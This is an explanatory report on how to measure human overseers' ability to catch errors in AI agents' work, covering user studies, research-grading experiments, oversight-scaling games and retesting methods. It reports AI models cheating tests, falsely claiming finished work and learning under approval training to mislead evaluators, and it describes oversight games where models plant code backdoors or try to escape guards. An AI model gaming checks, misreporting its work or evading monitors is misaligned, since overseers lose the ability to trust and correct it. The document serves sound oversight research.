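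In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which only two participants noticed.

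Errors like these are hard to spot because nothing in the answer looks odd. What counts as an error may also be unclear. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. To get a reliable ground truth, a tester has to settle such questions in the task itself, which makes the test easier to score but less like ordinary use.

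The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. But the researchers used different tasks for each summary, so the differences may come from the tasks. After the study had begun, they also decided to count "insufficient information" as a correct verdict for some tasks.

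The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page. A flowchart of the plan won't show that mistake, and the agent's written explanations may not either. Worledge and colleagues cite research by Turpin and colleagues (2023) showing that a model's explanation does not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. Finding the explanation convincing is therefore not enough to check the work.

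For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original log and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web and had about five minutes per answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

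| | Original log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when they accepted a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the whole gain came from the two correct answers that people had rejected with the original log. They caught the same number of errors with both displays. The new display seems to have helped them find those errors faster, but with so few people, the time difference could be due to chance.

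The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original log, people were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, so an organisation could have used their confidence to decide which approvals to check again. This difference disappeared with the new display, possibly because the researchers marked the requirements according to the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. However, the evidence for the rise in confidence is fairly weak, since the 95% interval for the effect only just excludes zero.

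*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) analysed three sessions in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The agents operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. Afterwards, an AI system went through every message and worked out who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

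The scientist caught another team member's error in 18% of the corrections in the first session, 8% in the second and 18% in the third. The lead agent caught between 41% and 48% of the corrected errors, including many of its own. These percentages leave out errors that nobody noticed, so they can't be read as the share of all errors caught. The classification is also imperfect, since a person who checked a sample of the reconstructed sequences of events confirmed between 62% and 86% of them, depending on the type and session.

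The individual cases show what kind of error a person can catch that the agents miss. In one, the scientist wanted to allow steps as small as 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, because the program wasn't using the setting. Luthra and colleagues report that the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at results. A test based only on an agent's log would therefore not measure part of what a good overseer does.

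### Why the catch rates cannot be ranked

The table puts the main results together. The ranges for case files cover the three levels of seriousness.

| Category and study | Overseers | Faulty items | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims (Jain and colleagues) | 475 online raters | No figure | No figure (75% of verdicts right) | No figure |
| Case files, no AI help (Worledge and colleagues) | Law students | 5–22% | 61–86% | 7–31% |
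| Case files, with AI help (Worledge and colleagues) | Law students | 5–22% | 82–94% | 9–18% |
| Code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 36 programmers | 67%, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects | No figure |
| Agents' web research, original log (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 technology workers | 50% | 54% | 8% |
| Agents' web research, new display (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | The same 12 | 50% | 54% | 0% |
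| Agents' X-ray experiments (Luthra and colleagues) | One scientist | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The law students and technology workers in this table were about equally good at telling sound work from flawed work. Law students without help caught 86% of minor defects in case files, while technology workers with the original log caught 54% of agents' wrong answers. But the students also rejected 31% of sound cases, and the technology workers rejected only 8% of correct answers. Converting both pairs of rates to d′ gives about 1.6 for the students and 1.5 for the technology workers, so nearly all of the difference in catch rates could come from the students' greater willingness to reject. The EduPanel experts had a d′ of 1.1.

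Ranking the categories by d′ would also be unreliable, because the items differ too much. If all six programs had been like the one that adds up charges and refunds, code would have looked like one of the easier categories to check. The agent study showed each participant only four wrong answers, so its result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

What counts as a catch also differs between the studies. The law students had a checklist that directed them to each possible problem, and they only had to mark a requirement as unmet. They got credit even if they had objected to the wrong part of it. The programmers had to think of the possible problems themselves and repair the defect.

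The share of faulty items also varied from 5% to 67%, and people often miss more faults when faults are rare.

A fair ranking would need randomly chosen outputs from each category, the same share of faults, similar time limits and one definition of a catch. It would also need comparable overseers, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Few people are competent to check both a debt-collection file and a Python program, and it is unclear what level of legal training is equivalent to five years of programming.

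## Measuring checks of research when experts disagree

Research is harder to judge than whether a court file proves a debtor's address, which three careful readers can usually settle. Two experts can follow every step of a research report and still disagree about whether its conclusion holds. A tester may then have no agreed answer to use in judging whether an overseer was right to approve the report.

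### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check even though they have no clear criteria. Almost everyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, though few people could write down rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which people misjudge in systematic ways. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much more capable one.

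Asking more experts does not remove a systematic error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. A panel of them would have wrongly agreed that it existed.

The definition is hard to apply because showing that human judgement is flawed on a task requires a correct answer from another source. We can be confident that a task belongs in this group only in hindsight or when somebody better informed can check the judgements.

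### How a safety assessment can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues apply this to the overall safety assessment, which is the estimated probability that the next AI system is not scheming. They describe two ways this estimate could be badly wrong even if no AI system is sabotaging the research.

In an output-level failure, a single study contains an error that nobody catches. For example, an AI agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

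In an aggregation-level failure, each study is right within its stated uncertainty, but people combine the studies wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next system is safe and all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start with a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper triples the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.002%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and all ten papers therefore provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5% (10% × 50%), roughly 3,000 times as high. (This assumes that the papers' results don't change how likely the theory is to be true.) An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely reduce the chance of scheming.

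Studies can share weaknesses because the agents that wrote them had the same training, because their reviewers have the same biases, or because they use the same methods. Reading only a few key papers simplifies the calculation, but the result then depends on the judgement of whoever chose the papers, who may be another AI agent.

Most of the premises rest on argument rather than measurement.

| Premise | Support |
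|---|---|
| People systematically misjudge some research | Historical cases such as the aether, and cited work on psychology |
| AI models produce flawed work on hard tasks | Measurements by other researchers |
| Reviewers find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research | Argument |
| Errors in different AI studies are more closely correlated than errors in human studies | Argument |
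| People who combine the studies may misjudge these correlations | Argument |

In AI developers' measurements on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures count detected errors, so they are good evidence that models produce bad work, but they don't show how much of it gets past reviewers. For that, we need to know the share of errors that reviewers catch in research reports, which is hard to measure for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give.

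### What agreement and disagreement reveal

The usual solution is to ask several experts and treat the majority verdict as ground truth. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who give different answers on a test can't both be completely right, but agreement on every answer doesn't rule out any score, because they could both be right every time or wrong every time.

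Disagreement between reviewers gives a minimum error rate. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If every paper had a correct decision, one committee was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least about 12.5%. It could be much higher, because both committees could be wrong about papers they agreed on.

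Sometimes there may be no single correct decision. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their differences were systematic rather than random. Interviews suggested they were applying different clinical frameworks. A majority vote would show which framework was most common on the panel, but not which was right.

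Experts are more useful when they list specific flaws independently, because the overlap between their lists helps estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose one expert finds 20 flaws in a report, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first expert found two-thirds of the second expert's flaws. If the first expert also found two-thirds of all the flaws, the report contains about 30. The two experts found 25 between them, so they missed about five. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low if both experts tend to notice the same flaws, and it leaves out any type of flaw that neither can see. Choosing experts with different training helps with both problems.

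*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a study of AI-assisted social science that uses agreement as a substitute for truth. AI agents carried out 200 research projects, half of them without supervision. In the other half, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the final paper. Three experts, who did not know which set-up had produced each project, found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised projects and 16% of the supervised ones.

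The experts' average kappa was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly high, but kappa doesn't measure how often all three missed the same flaw. The 16% failure rate also excludes projects that the person refused to publish because of a flaw. The experts found the method unconvincing in 35% of the supervised projects, more than twice the failure rate. Someone who refused to publish every project would have a failure rate of zero, so the rate doesn't measure how well the person told good projects from bad ones.

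### Research questions with unpublished answers

Finished but unpublished research is another source of answers. In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS to AI agents that had no access to the papers. The original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The advantage of this method is that the graders have spent months on the question and the agents can't look up the answer.

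One question was whether people can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

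The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews, and the agents had completed the engineering with little help. But the experiments were too small or poorly chosen to support the agents' conclusions. After a few ideas for a detector failed, one agent concluded that no detector of that kind could work, which the grader called "a huge leap". When the researchers repeated this task with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same problems.

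Two failures put only a loose limit on how often such agents succeed, because an agent that produced acceptable work 77% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The graders' reasons are better evidence than the count, because the same weaknesses appeared in both projects and in the repeat. However, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team chose questions typical of top conference papers, so agents might do better on more routine research.

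The study is even weaker evidence of how well anyone checks research, because there was no good AI paper to accept. The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over about 15 rounds and raised many of the same objections as the authors. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer might simply reject everything, so its high catch rate may not mean it can tell good papers from bad ones. A tester could find out by removing the names from the agents' papers and the authors' own papers and mixing them together. Even then, the authors' verdicts would be a good substitute for ground truth but not ground truth itself, because people who spend months on a question can become attached to a mistaken answer.

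*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used more questions and fixed the standard in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all with links to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents attempted each follow-up. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the honesty checks, often because the paper did not match the code or claimed work the agent had not done.

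Setting conditions beforehand lets graders answer many narrow questions instead of the vague one of whether a paper is good, and it stops them from adjusting their standards after seeing the results. But a paper could meet every condition and still draw the wrong conclusion, or fail for reasons that have little to do with its conclusion. In this study, 128 submissions had inadequate files or records, while 83 missed the scientific targets. The grader was GPT-6 Astra, an AI system that was also one of the nine competitors and got the highest scores. Anyone using these grades to test human overseers should first check a sample with the scientists who set the conditions.

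### Replication and planted errors

Replication provides an answer that doesn't depend on expert opinion. A tester could ask overseers which of an agent's experimental results will hold up, then have another team repeat the experiments. The team should write its own code and collect new data, because rerunning the agent's code would reproduce any bugs in it. A result can fail to replicate by chance, so the tester would need many results or large experiments.

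A successful replication confirms the result but not its interpretation. A model might get the same high score on an honesty test every time and still lie in situations that the test doesn't cover.

Planted errors can help measure how well reviewers check a report even when experts disagree about it as a whole, because nobody has to decide whether the rest of the report is sound. A tester could give half the reviewers the original report and the other half a copy with an error planted in one passage. If 45% of those with the altered copy object to that passage and 15% of those with the original do, the planted error raised objections by 30 percentage points. The 15% isn't a false-alarm rate, because the original passage may have a real flaw.

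Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger version of this test, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team searches for them with AI help. A tester could also give overseers reports that share a weakness. One group would read ten reports based on the same dataset, and another would read ten with similar results from separate datasets. If both groups were equally confident in the overall conclusion, the first group was probably ignoring the correlation between its reports. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing how well AI agents predict correlated events. People could take the same test, and testers could score the predictions once the outcomes were known.

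### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such answers.

Suppose a tester has 400 medical questions, each with four possible answers from four different specialists' fields. For each question, the tester picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. On average, the specialists will say yes to 100 questions and no to 300. If the model chose the rejected answer on 30 of those 300 questions, it made about 90 mistakes on them in total, because each time it was wrong, there was a one in three chance that the tester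 had asked about the answer it chose. The model was therefore right on about 210 of the 300 questions, or 70%.

The general formula is:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Here A is the model's accuracy, K is the number of options, and q is the share of these questions on which the model avoided the rejected option. In the example, q is 270/300, or 0.9, and A is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The formula holds because a right answer always avoids the rejected option, while a wrong one avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1).

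With 300 rejections, the estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, compared with about 5 points if the tester knew the right answer to all 300 questions. Matching the smaller margin with rejections alone would take 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions, or nearly four times as many in this example. The tester can also use the 100 questions on which the specialist said yes. If the model was right on 68 of them, averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 69% with a margin of about 7 points.

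These specialists' answers can also help test an overseer, a use Yin and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a family doctor has already accepted or rejected each of the model's 400 answers. The specialists have shown that 62 of those answers are wrong (30 among the rejections and 32 among the confirmations) and 68 are right. Because the tester chose the specialists at random, the 62 are a fair sample of the model's mistakes. The tester can therefore use them to estimate the doctor's catch rate, and use the 68 right answers to estimate the false-alarm rate.

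The method depends on choosing the specialist at random. If specialists could choose which option to reject, they might pick the most obviously wrong one. The model would rarely have chosen that option, so its accuracy would look too high. The specialists also have to be right. If 5% of the options they rejected were correct, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to score about 61%. A mistake that the specialists share would therefore distort this method too.

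Yin and colleagues tested the formula on a model that sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease and Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the medical abstracts, the formula gave an accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary answers. On the original set of 496 financial reports, it gave 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary answers, and the standard deviation of the estimate was about 16 points. This imprecision isn't surprising, because at an accuracy of 20% with 16 options, the formula needs about 71 times as many questions as ordinary answers do.

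In both tests, the researchers generated the "not this option" answers from the existing answer key, and no specialists took part. The results therefore support the mathematics, but not the assumption that specialists can reliably rule out answers in their own fields.

The method also needs a fixed list of options, which a research report doesn't have. Yin and colleagues suggest breaking up some open questions, for instance by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part. This works less well when each part of a report is sound but the parts don't fit together. A statistician and a biologist might each find nothing wrong in their own sections of a paper, even though the statistical test doesn't suit the biological data.

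### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can avoid much of this difficulty by writing formal proofs. If the checking software accepts every step, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, even if experts find the argument unconvincing or nobody can follow it.

A person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. Any claim about whole numbers that are both greater than ten and less than five is true, because there are no such numbers. This contradiction is obvious, but one spread over 20 definitions could be hard to notice.

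This check usually takes much less time than checking the proof. To measure how well people do it, a tester could take pairs of ordinary and formal statements that mathematicians have already matched, then alter half of the formal ones by dropping a condition or changing a definition. Overseers would decide whether each pair still matched. The tester could use software to prove that an altered statement differs from the original, for example by finding a case in which only one is true.

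Some parts of a research report, such as a statistical derivation or a claim about what an algorithm does, can be checked the same way. In the ten-paper example, software could verify that the safety assessment's 0.002% chance of scheming follows if the papers are independent, but a person would still have to judge whether they are.

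## How scores change as models improve

Suppose a tester measures how often reviewers catch errors in a model's research reports, and the developer then releases a better model. The reviewers are the same, but their catch rate was measured only on the old model's reports. The miss rate miss(M, k) depends on the model M as well as the category k, so the test needs to be repeated for each new model, and whenever a provider updates a model without renaming it.

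### Three effects on the catch rate

A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. Training the model on people's approval tends to remove only the errors that people notice.

Suppose an old model makes 70 easy errors and 30 hard ones in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer catches 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, or 72 of the 100 errors. The table compares this model with three possible successors.

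| Model | Errors | Caught | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| Half as many errors of each kind | 50 | 36 | 14 | 72% |
| Only 10 easy errors and 20 hard ones | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Training removed 60 of the 72 errors the reviewer caught | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |

If errors become rarer but don't otherwise change, the catch rate stays the same, except that people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If most of the easy errors disappear, the catch rate falls to 50%, but only about half as many errors get past the reviewer, so a falling catch rate is not always a bad sign.

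The last row is more worrying because the model makes 60% fewer errors, but just as many get past the reviewer as before. Anyone who judged the model by the reviewer's rejections would think errors had fallen by 83%, from 72 to 12. If training replaced some of the obvious errors with convincing ones, even more would get through.

Harder errors and training for approval both lower the catch rate, so a tester needs other evidence to tell them apart. The tester could record how long experts take to find each error. If experts take longer than before, the errors are probably harder for everyone. If experts take the same time but reviewers miss more errors, training for approval is a more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because experts may share some of the reviewers' blind spots.

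### Oversight as a contest

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to predict how oversight changes with the models' ability. They treat oversight as a game in which an attacker, called Houdini, tries to get past a guard. AI models play both roles against one another, and each model gets a separate rating for each role.

The researchers use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the guard has rating G and the attacker has rating H, then:

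P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When the attacker and guard have equal ratings, each wins half the time. If the attacker is rated 400 points higher, the guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They propose that skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability between two thresholds and stays flat outside them. Below the lower threshold, a model is too weak for extra ability to help. Above the upper one, extra ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses once a player is already perfect. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

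A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore lead to a gap of a different size in a particular game. For example, if both sides gain half a point of skill in the game for each point of general ability and are otherwise evenly matched, the gap in the game is 200 points, and the stronger side wins 76% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight. The last column gives their estimated success rates when the attacker is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability.

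| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among the players | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden flaw that a particular input triggers | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
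| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improve, attackers hardly do | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half the debates, so 51.7% is hardly a success.

Oversight can be done in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable attackers. A guard then has a 50% chance of success against an attacker with 400 points more general ability. With a model halfway between them, each of the two steps has a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. But without the guards' advantage, adding the halfway model lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

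The 400-point estimates go beyond the data. The tested models covered a range of only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The estimates assume that the lines continue without reaching the upper plateau.

The Backdoor Code ratings depend only on how guards handle attackers' attempts, so a guard that called every program suspicious would always win. Guards also won whenever attackers failed to produce a working backdoor, which happened often. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but guards found these no harder to detect, so greater ability doesn't always make faults subtler.

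All the guards and attackers were AI models, so applying the curves to people is an assumption. People have no Chatbot Arena rating, and a single rating would describe them poorly. A cardiologist may know more than a model about heart disease and much less about Python. People also don't get better at checking with each new model release.

### An early test of training for approval

In a 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues used human evaluators to compare small models (about 7 billion parameters) before and after RLHF. They recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers to questions about long passages. For a second task, ten engineering and computer science students judged programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew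 which version of the model had answered it.

The reading task used two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
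|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The reading questions had two options, so with the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than guessing.

The models' accuracy barely changed, so rarer errors can't explain these results. Wen and colleagues calculated the catch rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the lower rates either. The researchers also trained models to be correct instead of to win approval, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

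In a later review, Chandna and colleagues found that the training had given the models little chance to learn the right answers. For the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never received the stories. The code also cut short roughly 30% of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. With full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people, so the catch rates after the corrected training are unknown.

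They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment measures how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters. At most, we can conclude from its numbers that catch rates can fall by 18 to 24 points when training rewards approval and the model can rarely learn the truth.

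### Will checking keep getting harder?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to spot than errors in human research: training for approval, mistakes unlike human ones, studies that share weaknesses, arguments that people can't follow, and a volume of research that may force reviewers to rush. Some mistakes of the second kind may be very hard to notice. For example, models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the style of a safety test written by an AI agent could reveal to the model being tested that it is a test. A human reviewer probably wouldn't think to check for this.

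Unfamiliar mistakes can be easy to notice, as when early image generators drew hands with six fingers. But raters mark down obvious mistakes, so training tends to remove them first. Reviewers are more likely to miss the unfamiliar mistakes that remain.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. If raters reward those features, training could produce long, formal answers with many citations, whether or not the answers are right.

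Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch. Their argument is mainly a prediction, and regular tests could show whether it is coming true.

One reply is that reviewers will have better AI assistants. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automating the research could widen this gap, or narrow it by helping people oversee the work better. Engels and colleagues' results give the reply some support. More capable models were better guards in all four games, though only slightly better at finding backdoors.

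An assistant can help people check a model's outputs only if it notices errors those people miss. It is less likely to do so if it makes the same mistakes as the model.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined 130 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

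Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore use:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models would be expected to agree on 82% of questions by chance but agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

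*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate pairs chose the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both use results from the same public leaderboard.

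Suppose a model gets 100 four-option questions wrong, and an assistant checks it by answering each question itself and objecting when its answer differs. The assistant also gets 50 of them wrong. If it picked its wrong answers at random, about 17 would match the model's, and it would object on the other 83 questions. If 60% of its wrong answers matched the model's, that would be 30 matches, and it would object on only 70. As models become more accurate, the assistant may get fewer questions wrong, but a larger share of its wrong answers may match the model's.

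AI judges showed this weakness in both studies. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. They underestimated models more accurate than themselves because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. An assistant that is weaker than the model it checks may therefore raise more false alarms. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

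These findings weaken the reply but don't refute it. An assistant can run a program or look up a source, and may recognise a mistake even if it would have made the same one itself. Goel and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions and did not show that similarity causes the judges' bias. Neither study tested people working with an assistant.

A tester can measure an assistant's benefit directly by recording which errors people miss alone and how many of those the assistant finds. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors and an assistant catches 70. If the two missed errors independently, the assistant would find 28 of the reviewer's 40 missed errors, and together they could catch 88. If the assistant finds only 12 of the 40, they could catch at most 72. The tester should repeat this measurement for each new pair of model and assistant.

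### Retesting on each new model

A tester can use the following procedure whenever a developer releases or updates a model:

1. Give the new model the same tasks as the old one, and establish the ground truth for its outputs. Add some new tasks, because the new model may have seen answers to the old ones in training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research whose results appeared after their training data ends, but such questions expire once a newer model's data include those results.

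2. Mix in a fixed set of faulty and sound outputs from earlier models. Keep this set secret, and give it to overseers from the same pool who haven't seen it before. If they use an AI assistant, test one group with the old assistant and another with the new one.

3. Plot the catch rate against the model's general ability, with a separate line for each category and level of difficulty. Use experts' time to find each fault as the measure of difficulty. Report the false-alarm rate and the number of faults missed per 1,000 outputs as well.

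The fixed set shows whether the overseers have changed. Suppose the catch rates are as follows.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 62% | 66% |
| Current model's outputs | 60% | 48% |

The new group of overseers caught slightly more faults in the fixed set, perhaps because they were more skilled or stricter. If this raised their catch rate on the current model's outputs by the same amount, the new outputs lowered the catch rate by about 16 points, not 12. If each percentage were based on 300 independent verdicts on faulty outputs, the margin of error on the 16 points would be about 11 points either way.

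Extending the plotted lines far beyond the tested models is risky. Suppose a reviewer starts 400 Elo points ahead of a model at a task, and each new model gains 200 points. The reviewer's success rate would be 91% with the first model, 76% with the second, 50% with the third and 24% with the fourth. A straight line through the first two results would predict 61% for the third, which is 11 percentage points too high.

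The tester should therefore state which models the trend line covers and extend it by at most one release. Even that is unsafe if the developer has changed how it trains the model, for example by relying more on human approval. The tester should also write down a prediction before each test and record afterwards how far off it was. If the last two predictions were off by 12 and 15 points and the prediction for the next model is 50%, the actual score could easily be 35% or 65%. The organisation then needs a new test before it relies on anyone's approval of that model's outputs.

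## Testing whether the measurement is valid

An organisation can retest its reviewers on every new model and still get misleading scores. The answer key may be wrong, or reviewers may recognise planted faults by their style or check more carefully in a test than at work. Testers can look for each problem, and their findings limit what they can claim.

### Repeated verdicts

A tester can check whether a score is repeatable by showing overseers some of the same outputs a few weeks later, when they have probably forgotten them. For example, a reviewer might judge the same 50 faulty outputs twice.

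| | Rejected the second time | Accepted the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the first time | 24 | 8 |
| Accepted the first time | 6 | 12 |

The catch rate barely changed, from 64% to 60%. But the reviewer gave the same verdict on only 36 of the 50 outputs (72%). About 53% would have matched by chance, so kappa is about 0.41. The inconsistency at least makes a second look worthwhile, because the two looks together caught 38 of the 50 faults (76%). If the reviewer had repeated every verdict, a second look would have caught nothing new, and the organisation would have needed a different reviewer to catch more.

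A test that ranks reviewers also needs to rank them consistently. To check this, the tester can split the outputs into two random halves and see whether the reviewers who do well on one half also do well on the other. If the correlation between the halves is r, the reliability of the whole test is roughly 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.3 gives a reliability of 0.46, which means more than half of the variation in reviewers' scores is noise.

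The tester should also compare overseers with one another. If they often disagree, they may be applying different standards. For example, one may count missing documentation as a fault while another doesn't. High agreement is less informative, because overseers may share blind spots.

### Choice blindness

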